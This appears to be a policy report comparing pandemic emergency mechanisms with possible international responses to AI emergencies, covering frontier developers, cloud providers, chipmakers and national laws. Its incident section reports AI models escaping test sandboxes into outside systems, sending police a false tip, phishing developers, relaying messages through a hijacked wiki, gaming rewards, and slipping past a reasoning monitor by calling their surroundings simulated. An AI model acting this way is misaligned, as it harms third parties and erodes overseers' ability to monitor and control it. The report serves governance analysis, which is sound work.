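The two vaccine percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%. They apply to doses as they are produced, so WHO does not have to wait until richer governments have received their full orders. If a company makes five million doses a week and has agreed to donate 10% and reserve 10%, WHO receives 500,000 free doses that week and can buy another 500,000. A company could instead reserve doses and grant licences, and donate nothing. Most contracts with vaccine makers combine donated and reserved doses, according to Knowledge Ecology International (2023), a non-profit that works on access to medicines.

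WHO has signed 15 contracts with vaccine and antiviral manufacturers, including five multinationals. WHO says the contracts secure about four times as much pandemic vaccine as was available during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. Two large makers of diagnostic tests and 76 research institutions have also signed. Research institutions do not have to offer anything in return, but 29 did, mostly training for laboratories.

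Companies have good reasons to sign the contract. They need the viruses, and signing costs them little until a pandemic begins. They can choose the commitments that suit them, and at least every four years they and WHO review whether circumstances have changed. Vaccine makers are also used to promising doses in advance. GSK has reserved 85 million doses for 12 European countries and has agreements with the United States, Canada and WHO, as Fierce Pharma's *With an eye on future pandemics* reported.

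WHO has not yet had to rely on these contracts in an influenza pandemic. A government might ban vaccine exports from a factory on its territory, because WHO's contract binds the company but not the government. The model contract provides for binding arbitration, but a ruling might come too late to be much use.

The Framework is also limited to influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. It excludes seasonal flu and all other diseases, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*. It therefore could not have secured any products for the 2026 Ebola emergency. In 2019 member states closed part of a loophole by also requiring a contract for some indirect uses of the material.

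### Extending the contracts to other diseases

The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, would apply this approach to other pathogens. Article 12 sets out what participating manufacturers would have to promise WHO in legally binding contracts ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

| | Influenza contracts (2011) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Influenza with pandemic potential | Pathogens with pandemic potential, which states have yet to define |
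| Share of production | Usually 10% for each vaccine option, negotiable from 5% to 20% | A target of 20% of vaccines, treatments and tests |
| Donation | Optional | At least 10% of production |
| When the share is due | An influenza pandemic | A pandemic emergency |
| Present state | In use | Waiting for an annex |

The 20% target applies only to a pandemic emergency, so it would not have covered the 2026 Ebola epidemic. For a public health emergency of international concern, Article 12 requires the annex to include options for access to products but sets no percentage.

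None of this can operate until states agree on the annex, which will set the rules for sharing pathogens and benefits. They missed their May 2026 deadline, and the new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. In October, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that states had not yet settled which pathogens to cover or whether to exclude influenza. A ninth round of talks opened on 2 November.

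The main dispute is over when a company's obligations should begin. Under the African countries' proposal, countries or regional bodies would keep control of pathogen samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a contract with WHO before getting access. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported that the European Union opposed standard contracts and that its chief negotiator had criticised a "transactional approach". Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains, though, that both sides' proposals include binding contracts. The EU is concerned that imposing full obligations at the earliest stages of research could slow it down, burden small companies, and encourage firms to avoid the system.

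Firms can avoid the system if they can get the same information elsewhere. In January 2020 companies began designing COVID-19 vaccines from a genome sequence that scientists had posted online, without needing a sample from WHO. Love (2026) therefore argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that access to pathogens gives WHO unreliable leverage. It would also be hard to prove which sequence a manufacturer had used. Love suggests that governments attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the finished product, since every manufacturer needs permission to sell.

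Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan's delegate answered the point about alternative sources at the November talks, saying that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. This is a fair point about physical samples and about companies that want legal certainty. But Love's argument seems stronger for a pathogen whose sequence is already public, because a company in a hurry could use it. Love's solution would again depend on governments, though, and a government might hesitate to delay a vaccine its own population needed in order to secure doses for others.

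One advantage of contracts over a treaty is that a company can accept obligations even if its government does not. BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reported that the United States will not be bound by the Pandemic Agreement, but an American manufacturer could still sign a contract with WHO.

Associations of drug and vaccine makers have also made a voluntary pledge, the Berlin Declaration, to reserve part of real-time production for priority groups in poorer countries, according to IFPMA's *pandemic preparedness*. This could cover products for which no company has signed a contract, but an association's pledge is much harder than a contract to enforce against a particular manufacturer.

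### Publicly funded flights

When commercial airlines leave, public bodies can pay for flights instead. The World Food Programme (WFP), a UN agency, runs the UN Humanitarian Air Service, usually with aircraft chartered from private operators. WFP started the service for the Ebola response on 16 August 2014, eight days after WHO declared the emergency. By the end of 2015 it had made 5,473 take-offs and carried 31,777 passengers and 202 tonnes of light cargo, according to WFP's *Standard Project Report 2015*. In 2015 it also carried out 68 medical evacuations of humanitarian staff, including some with Ebola symptoms, whom commercial providers had refused to carry.

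The UN service was small at first. It had carried only 4,264 passengers by 21 December 2014 (WFP 2014), or about 34 a day. Gambia Bird alone had offered more than 400 seats a day on its Freetown and Monrovia routes before it stopped flying them. Many of those seats may have been empty, and most of the passengers were probably not aid workers, so the UN service did not need to replace them all. But about 87% of the UN service's passengers travelled after 21 December, when the worst months of the epidemic were over.

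The flights also needed governments' permission to land. Senegal opened a humanitarian corridor through Dakar only on 25 September, 40 days after the service began, and flights to Accra in Ghana started on 15 October. WFP later built a terminal at Dakar with medical screening. In 2026, the suspensions in Uganda and the DRC exempted humanitarian flights from the start.

Money was another constraint. In December 2014 WFP was $68 million short of the $178.5 million it needed for its logistics services for the Ebola response. These services included warehouses, treatment centres and internet connections as well as aircraft, so the cost per seat can't be calculated from these figures.

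Some companies helped voluntarily. The shipping company Maersk donated transport for 488 containers of relief supplies, and UPS and Cologne's airport provided staff and a staging area from which agencies sent over 900 tonnes of cargo. WFP concluded that private companies should join the planning at the start of a crisis.

The air service was meant for people working on the response, not local residents. More than 150 organisations had used it by December 2015, according to WFP's *Who, Where and When*.

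### Speed, coverage and force

| Method | Speed | Coverage | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Days | Potentially the whole sector, through trade bodies | None |
| Aviation rules | Days for advice; usually years for new standards | Airlines in every state that applies the rules | Binding on matters such as reporting illness, but only advice on keeping routes open |
| Contracts | Years to negotiate, but ready when a pandemic begins | Companies that sign; so far only for influenza | Legally binding, with arbitration |
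| Publicly funded flights | Days to start, months to expand | Aid workers and relief supplies | Airlines need not agree to return, but governments must let the aircraft land |

Of these methods, only the contracts with vaccine makers depend on WHO having something companies want. WHO has nothing comparable to offer an airline. It cannot exempt a crew from another country's entry ban or fill an empty aircraft, so copying the influenza contracts would not bring back a carrier like KLM. An international body for AI would have the same problem unless it controlled something developers needed.

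Instead of virus samples, a government or aid agency could offer an airline a regular fee in return for a promise to keep a certain number of seats available during an emergency. The payments would have to begin before an outbreak, since in 2014 airlines were already suspending flights within days of WHO's declaration.

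## Which AI firms would have to act in an emergency, and what could each do?

An AI emergency is an AI-related event so serious, and so likely to cross borders, that states would need to respond together. It would probably involve far fewer companies than an outbreak does. IATA has more than 300 member airlines, and when one drops a route, another can often take it over within weeks. Only a few firms can train the most capable AI models, and a new competitor would need years to catch up.

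The firms that matter most are frontier developers, which train the most capable models; cloud providers, which rent out the data-centre computing used to train and run models; and chipmakers, which design or manufacture the processors. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) argue that responsibilities should follow each actor's actual control over models and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. By that standard, developers could do the most in the first hours and chipmakers very little.

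### How few firms there are, and where

| Layer | Main firms | Concentration | Where the firms are based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some way behind | Three firms make the strongest publicly available models | United States, China |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China | The three American firms took a little over 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 | United States, China |
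| Chip designers | Nvidia, with smaller shares for AMD, Google and Huawei | Nvidia accounted for at least three-quarters of AI chip sales in 2025, by most estimates | United States, China |
| Chip manufacturers | TSMC | One firm makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips | Taiwan |

The supply chain is even more concentrated further up, where the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. General cloud spending is only a rough guide to AI computing, because some developers also use their own data centres or specialised providers.

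An official could therefore reach every important firm with a short list of telephone numbers. Most of those firms, however, are in the United States. A host state is one that can legally order a firm to act because the firm, its staff or its equipment is there. During the West African Ebola epidemic, a country that had lost its British flights could still turn to a Belgian or Moroccan airline. But if the US government, as host state, declined to act on an AI alert, no other state would have comparable power over the three leading developers.

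The layers also overlap. Google develops models, rents out computing power and designs chips. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A cloud provider asked to suspend service to a developer might therefore lose a large customer and damage its own investment.

### Frontier developers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can, within hours, block a customer, add a filter, limit the model to selected users or switch it off. It can also withdraw a faulty version fairly quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering and began removing the update within four days.

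Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of work it halted in 2026. On 23 July it began checking whether its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It found signs that they had and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

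Its other measures took longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several:

- In February it discarded three days of a model's training after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards.
- In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them.
- It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.
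- After the July discoveries it paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks.

No government had ordered any of this, so it is good evidence that a developer can interrupt training without ruining the model. It is weaker evidence about a long pause, because Anthropic chose what to stop and for how long, and most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August.

A developer can also see much of what its customers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when to share. A customer it bans can also try a rival's model, and the rival may not know about the ban.

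Developers often don't see what happens after a model has answered. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, who observed that developers understand how a model behaves, while the businesses that build products on it see its real-world effects. Confidentiality clauses typically prevent the two from seeing each other's data. If a hospital's AI system began giving dangerous advice, the hospital might not know that other customers had the same problem, and the developer might not know that anyone had been hurt.

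A developer cannot undo what a model has already done, such as code it has written or messages it has sent. Restricting a model to trusted users may fail, for example if one of them shares a password. If someone steals the model, switching off the developer's servers does not stop the stolen copy.

### Cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer is using, where those chips are, and how much data goes in and out. It can suspend the account within hours. But it does not normally inspect what the customer stores or computes, because contracts, privacy law and encryption limit this.

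Even so, the amount of computing can be revealing. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals for an international agreement would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation. One threshold, from a US executive order that is no longer in force, was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second, so the training run takes

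10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

No provider could overlook a customer using 100,000 chips for a month. It still could not tell from this whether the model was dangerous.

Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. A model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fills about 500 gigabytes if each takes one byte, so it fits on a single server with eight chips of 80 gigabytes each. A cloud provider has many customers who rent that much computing. If the emergency were a stolen model running on a few rented servers, the provider would probably need a name or an account number from someone else before it could act.

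On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's services. It said it had relied on its own business records and not looked at the customer's content. The first warning came from journalists, and the company took seven weeks to act on it. In an AI emergency, a provider might have a clearer reason to hurry, but it would have the same difficulty confirming what the customer was doing.

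Over months, a provider could check customers' identities more carefully, require large customers to explain what they are training, and agree with competitors on how to handle a suspended account. Without such an agreement, a suspended customer can take its data to a competitor. A provider has no control over a developer's own data centres.

### Chipmakers

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". These properties make chips useful for long-term regulation, but they do not make chipmakers much help in a sudden emergency.

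A chipmaker can hold back shipments within days, but the chips already in data centres keep working for years. If the world's stock of AI computing doubles every year, it grows by about 6% a month (2<sup>1/12</sup> ≈ 1.06). If every chipmaker stopped shipping for a month, the world would still have about 94% (1 ÷ 1.06) of the computing it would otherwise have had. After a year's halt, it would have half. Stopping shipments could slow the next generation of models but would hardly affect a model that was already causing harm.

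Chipmakers also can't always tell where their chips are. They know the first buyer, but distributors resell chips, server manufacturers build them into other products, and smugglers move them across borders. A chipmaker can withhold software updates and technical support from a customer it distrusts, but the software the customer already has will keep running.

A control built into the chip could change this. The control closest to use is location verification, in which a chip exchanges signals with servers at known places and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location-verification software that data-centre operators could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. These checks would help a government find smuggled chips but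 would not let Nvidia turn them off.

A remote off switch would be much more useful in an emergency, and much harder to get buyers to accept. Customers abroad would have reason to avoid chips that a foreign government might order disabled. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China. A few days later, in August 2025, the company said that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. Adding a switch to new chips would also leave out the ones already sold.

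### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers.

No firm can recall a model once its weights have been released for download. The developer can take the model off its website, and hosting platforms can remove their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep running it, alter it or pass it on. The developer receives no record of how people use these downloaded copies, so it can't stop or report misuse. Someone who has the weights can also remove a filter that the developer added.

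Software companies could still fix the weaknesses that an open-weight model was exploiting. Cloud providers could refuse to host it, which would matter for the largest models, since few people own a suitable server. But smaller models can run on a good home computer. In an alert about one of these, advising potential victims how to protect themselves would be more useful than asking the developer to withdraw the model.

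A developer can correct a mistake on its own service after release, but with an open-weight model, a single firm can prevent the harm only before publication. An emergency alert would usually come after publication.

### Who learned first in 2026

Companies disclosed several events in 2026 in which AI models acted on outside systems during tests. None was an AI emergency, but they show how long companies take to disclose such events.

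| Event | When it happened | When it was discovered, and by whom | When those affected were told | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July, Anthropic | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | January | August, Anthropic | By 9 September | 9 September |
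| A Claude model sent police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September, Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October |
| AI agents targeted a real software project during a UK government test | Around late July | Within about a week, the UK's AI Security Institute | Not stated | 4 August |

In the first case, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and neither had Anthropic. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its records two days later and found all three break-ins the day after that. A competitor's public warning led it to search and to stop its tests without any order. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that an international alert could work through information alone. However, Anthropic had to do little in response,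 since searching old records and pausing tests is much less of a burden than withdrawing a product.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs but missed a set that contained the January break-in. In August, Anthropic found the break-in while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A company can therefore overlook an event for seven months even when no one else is able to find it.

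One outside organisation did notice part of what had happened. In one of the three break-ins, a Claude model had published a harmful software package on a public repository, and the repository's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. The repository's operators did not know that an AI model was responsible, much as the doctors in Johannesburg who were treating the passenger from the *Hondius* did not yet know that he had hantavirus.

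The police case drew the most public anger. During an internal test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where it submitted a form saying it might have information, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), they called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

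The delay was 81 days. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, and then took nine days to tell the police. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an event would have affected only those nine days. To shorten the first 72 days, Anthropic would have had to monitor its tests more closely as they ran. It has since cut live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

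Even good monitoring may miss serious incidents. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the earlier break-ins, the monitors that review a model's reasoning after a test would have missed the most worrying break-in. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The monitors that block actions as they happen did better.

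A company's first explanation may also need correcting. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic revised its explanation voluntarily and has given METR wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks. But in the meantime, outsiders had only the company's account. An international body that received an early report would have to treat it as provisional, much as WHO treats a suspected case.

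The British case is different because a government body made the discovery. The AI Security Institute was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI when agents created false identities and tried to insert malicious code into a real project (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the Anthropic agent also sent deceptive emails to developers. The institute published its findings within about a week of the tests, far sooner than Anthropic found its own cases. A state with skilled testers need not wait for a company to report, but it does need the company to provide access unless the model can be downloaded.

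International organisations learned of these events largely from the press. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September and draws on a press article. In October Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved American public agencies, and notified the agencies. Many governments have no established way to receive such reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

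### Asking firms to stop instead of continue

In the Ebola emergencies, WHO wanted transport to continue, but airlines suspended flights. In an AI alert, the aim would often be the reverse, to get a company to stop something profitable, such as selling access to a model or training the next one.

This makes part of the problem easier, because a host state that agreed with the alert would need to forbid an activity rather than compel one.

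The company's incentives are another matter. Let *B* be what a developer gains by continuing, *L* the losses that would fall on the developer itself if things went wrong, and *X* the harm to everyone else. Left to itself, the company stops if

*L* > *B*

but for the world as a whole it should stop if

*L* + *X* > *B*.

An alert mainly provides information about *X*, which the company does not bear. Similarly, WHO's advice did not address KLM's main cost. An AI alert would affect the developer's decision more if a government penalized companies for ignoring it, or if customers and staff would blame the company for carrying on, because both increase *L*. Some developers may also care about *X* for its own sake, and Anthropic's pauses suggest that this can affect their decisions.

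The size of *B* depends on what competitors do. A developer that withdraws a model alone may lose its customers permanently, but if every developer withdraws similar models at once, the customers have no better alternative. In August, Anthropic drew a related distinction between slowing down within one company and slowing down across the industry. It said that an industry-wide slowdown requires coordination between government and industry, and that it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible. Each company would therefore lose less by accepting a joint request than by accepting a request made to it alone, provided that it could check that the others had complied.

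Compliance is harder to check with AI developers than it was with airlines. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has paused a training run when it says it has, whereas passengers know at once when an airline cancels a route.

The number of firms that must cooperate also differs. In 2014 even one willing airline helped, because it kept a connection open. If the danger comes from an ability that several AI models share, one unwilling developer could defeat the request. Having few developers makes cooperation easier to secure, but only until others catch up or someone publishes a comparable model for download.

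### When stopping does the harm

Not every AI emergency would fit this pattern. Firms may also react too strongly, and cut off people who have done nothing wrong.

Cloud providers have suspended customers in other contexts. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's services a few days later, and employees, who were not the reason for the sanctions, lost access to their email. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi. A provider that received a vague alert about a dangerous use of AI might likewise suspend any customer that seemed to fit the description, since missing the right one would be riskier than annoying a few others. If it suspended an AI developer, every hospital, school and business using that developer's models on the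 provider's servers would lose access to them too.

Insurers could cause a similar retreat from AI, even though they don't control the models. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that stop general business liability policies from covering harm from generative AI. If an insurer went further and excluded all losses involving AI once an international body had declared an emergency, a clinic that used a model to type up doctors' notes would lose cover for it, even if the emergency concerned a different company's model. Its managers might well switch the tool off. An exclusion limited to the models named in the alert would avoid this. Insurers can also encourage preparation, for example by charging less to a business that can operate safely without its AI system for a week. They are less useful for early warning,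 because they usually hear of a problem only when a customer makes a claim.

Developers' own caution can also have drawbacks. After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and resumed them once the testers had accepted stricter practices. The pause was reasonable, but people outside the company rely on such tests to find out what a new model can do. Some of Anthropic's partners use models with fewer safeguards to defend computer systems. If a developer withdrew such a model during a wave of cyberattacks, defenders would lose access to it, while attackers could keep using downloaded models.

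In that situation a government might want the developer to keep the model running for hospitals and power companies, and the cloud provider to give those customers priority. Like WHO with the airlines, the government would be asking for a service to continue. The developer might refuse for reasons much like the airlines' reasons: its staff think the model is unsafe, its insurer has withdrawn cover, or another country has threatened it with penalties.

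## Which national laws could carry an international alert to an AI firm?

A government that wants a developer to withdraw a model, or to keep one running for hospitals, needs a law that lets it insist. An international alert would depend on the same laws if the body issuing it had no power over companies:

international body → host state → national law → firm

Two kinds of law matter here. A reporting duty makes a company tell an authority about an incident, while a power to order lets an authority make the company do something. A state can have either without the other. California can fine a developer for concealing a serious incident but has no specific power to make it switch the model off, while the US Commerce Department can block a shipment of chips without having received a report. An alert can compel a firm only where some authority has a power to order. Reporting duties carry information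 from firms to authorities, and may be how an international body learns that there is something to warn about.

### Reporting in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The EU can therefore regulate the leading American developers, but its power over them comes mainly from being a large market for their products.

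Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The article gives no number of days. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does:

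| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) expect this rule to encourage companies to share information quickly.

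Article 73 separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They have 15 days to report, ten if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. They normally report to national authorities. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed this for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. Most of them now report to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority (Article 75(1a), official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This should help the AI Office notice similar failures in several countries. But the Omnibus also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, so the AI Office may receive few of these reports at first.

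The Act may not cover incidents during testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI probably had no duty to report its models' escape in July, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product. Küsters's reading therefore seems better than one that counts an agent's escape onto another company's servers as real-world testing. The early Claude Opus 4.6 that entered outside systems in January may have been exempt for the same reason, but the version on sale would not have been.

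Companies sometimes report even when the rules are in dispute. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send one another messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard.

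### What the Commission can order

In September 2026 the same spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall the strongest measure in the Act. The process for a general-purpose model runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information.
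2. If these are insufficient, or if there is reason to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion would face a maximum fine of about €1.1 billion. The Omnibus adds daily penalties for products, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. These penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or €5 million a day for the same company. A developer could not easily treat such sums as an ordinary business expense.

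The AI Office gained these powers only on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the resulting inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. In November the Commission was still asking the companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission might move faster if people were dying, but so far it has used its powers to investigate past events, not to stop one in progress.

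An international alert has no formal role in this process, but it could set the process in motion. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. The panel's alert must give reasons and identify the developer, but the article does not prevent the panel from relying on a warning from abroad. National authorities can also ask the AI Office to examine a developer's product, but the office has up to four months to tell them whether it will act.

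The Commission's orders also apply only to the EU market, so customers in Brazil or Japan could continue to use a model after a recall. An order probably would not cover a model that a developer used only inside its own offices in California.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies.

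SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Claude break-ins of 2026 hurt nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the law probably did not require a report.

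New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. A December 2025 presidential order set out to challenge state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally requires an act of Congress.

Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so an alert could reach a developer indirectly. If a framework commits the company to withdraw a model when credible evidence shows that its safeguards have failed, an international alert could supply that evidence, and the state could penalise the company if it broke that commitment. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code similarly requires a signatory that finds a model's risk unacceptable to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.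 In each case the developer first decides whether the evidence meets its own standard, and a developer that expects such alerts has a reason to write a vague framework.

### Federal powers in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so officials responding to an alert would have to use laws written for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill certain orders first and allocate scarce goods and services for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The government could use it to make a cloud provider serve hospitals before other customers. The act is much less suited to stopping a service. It also lets the government demand information from industry, a power President Biden used in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the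 order in January 2025. Congress has to renew the act's main powers periodically.

Export controls are better at stopping an activity, and they can work quickly. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a licence for a particular product. In April 2025 it told Nvidia to obtain a licence before selling the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia soon said it expected losses of about $5.5 billion. The same method could halt chip shipments to a company named in an alert. But export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreign nationals, so they would not stop an American developer from running a dangerous model on servers in the United States for domestic customers.

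The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a similar limit. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. This power would suit a case where a foreign group had stolen a model and was renting American servers to run it, but would be a poor fit for a fault in a developer's own product.

A determined administration may still find a way to act on an alert. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Trump administration temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic that year to keep US adversaries from using their technology. The government can therefore constrain the leading developers when it sees a threat to national security. But those restrictions concerned who could use the models, and an order to shut a model down for everyone would be more likely to be challenged in court.

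Companies also made promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Accord is voluntary, so it gives the government no new power to issue orders.

### China

China has the clearest legal basis for treating an AI incident as an emergency. Zhang and colleagues explain that its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025, the government's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention.

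In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They ask companies to prepare in advance, monitor what goes into and comes out of their models, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review their response afterwards. The guidelines are advisory, and Zhang and colleagues think China's preparation for catastrophic AI risks remains underdeveloped. Existing rules concentrate on prohibited content and ordinary security failures. The researchers would require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

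The binding deadlines come from cybersecurity law. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical information systems must report a relatively serious cyber incident within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. Both deadlines are much shorter than the American and European ones. The theft of a model would probably qualify as a cyber incident, but a model giving users dangerous biological advice might not.

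China's government also has broad powers to order companies to act during an emergency, including by closing premises and requisitioning property, but it may seldom need to use them. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, stopped their chatbots from answering questions from photographs. Whether or not an official ordered this, competing developers restricted a popular feature at the same time, as an international alert might recommend. But they gave up far less than they would by withdrawing a model, and only for a few days.

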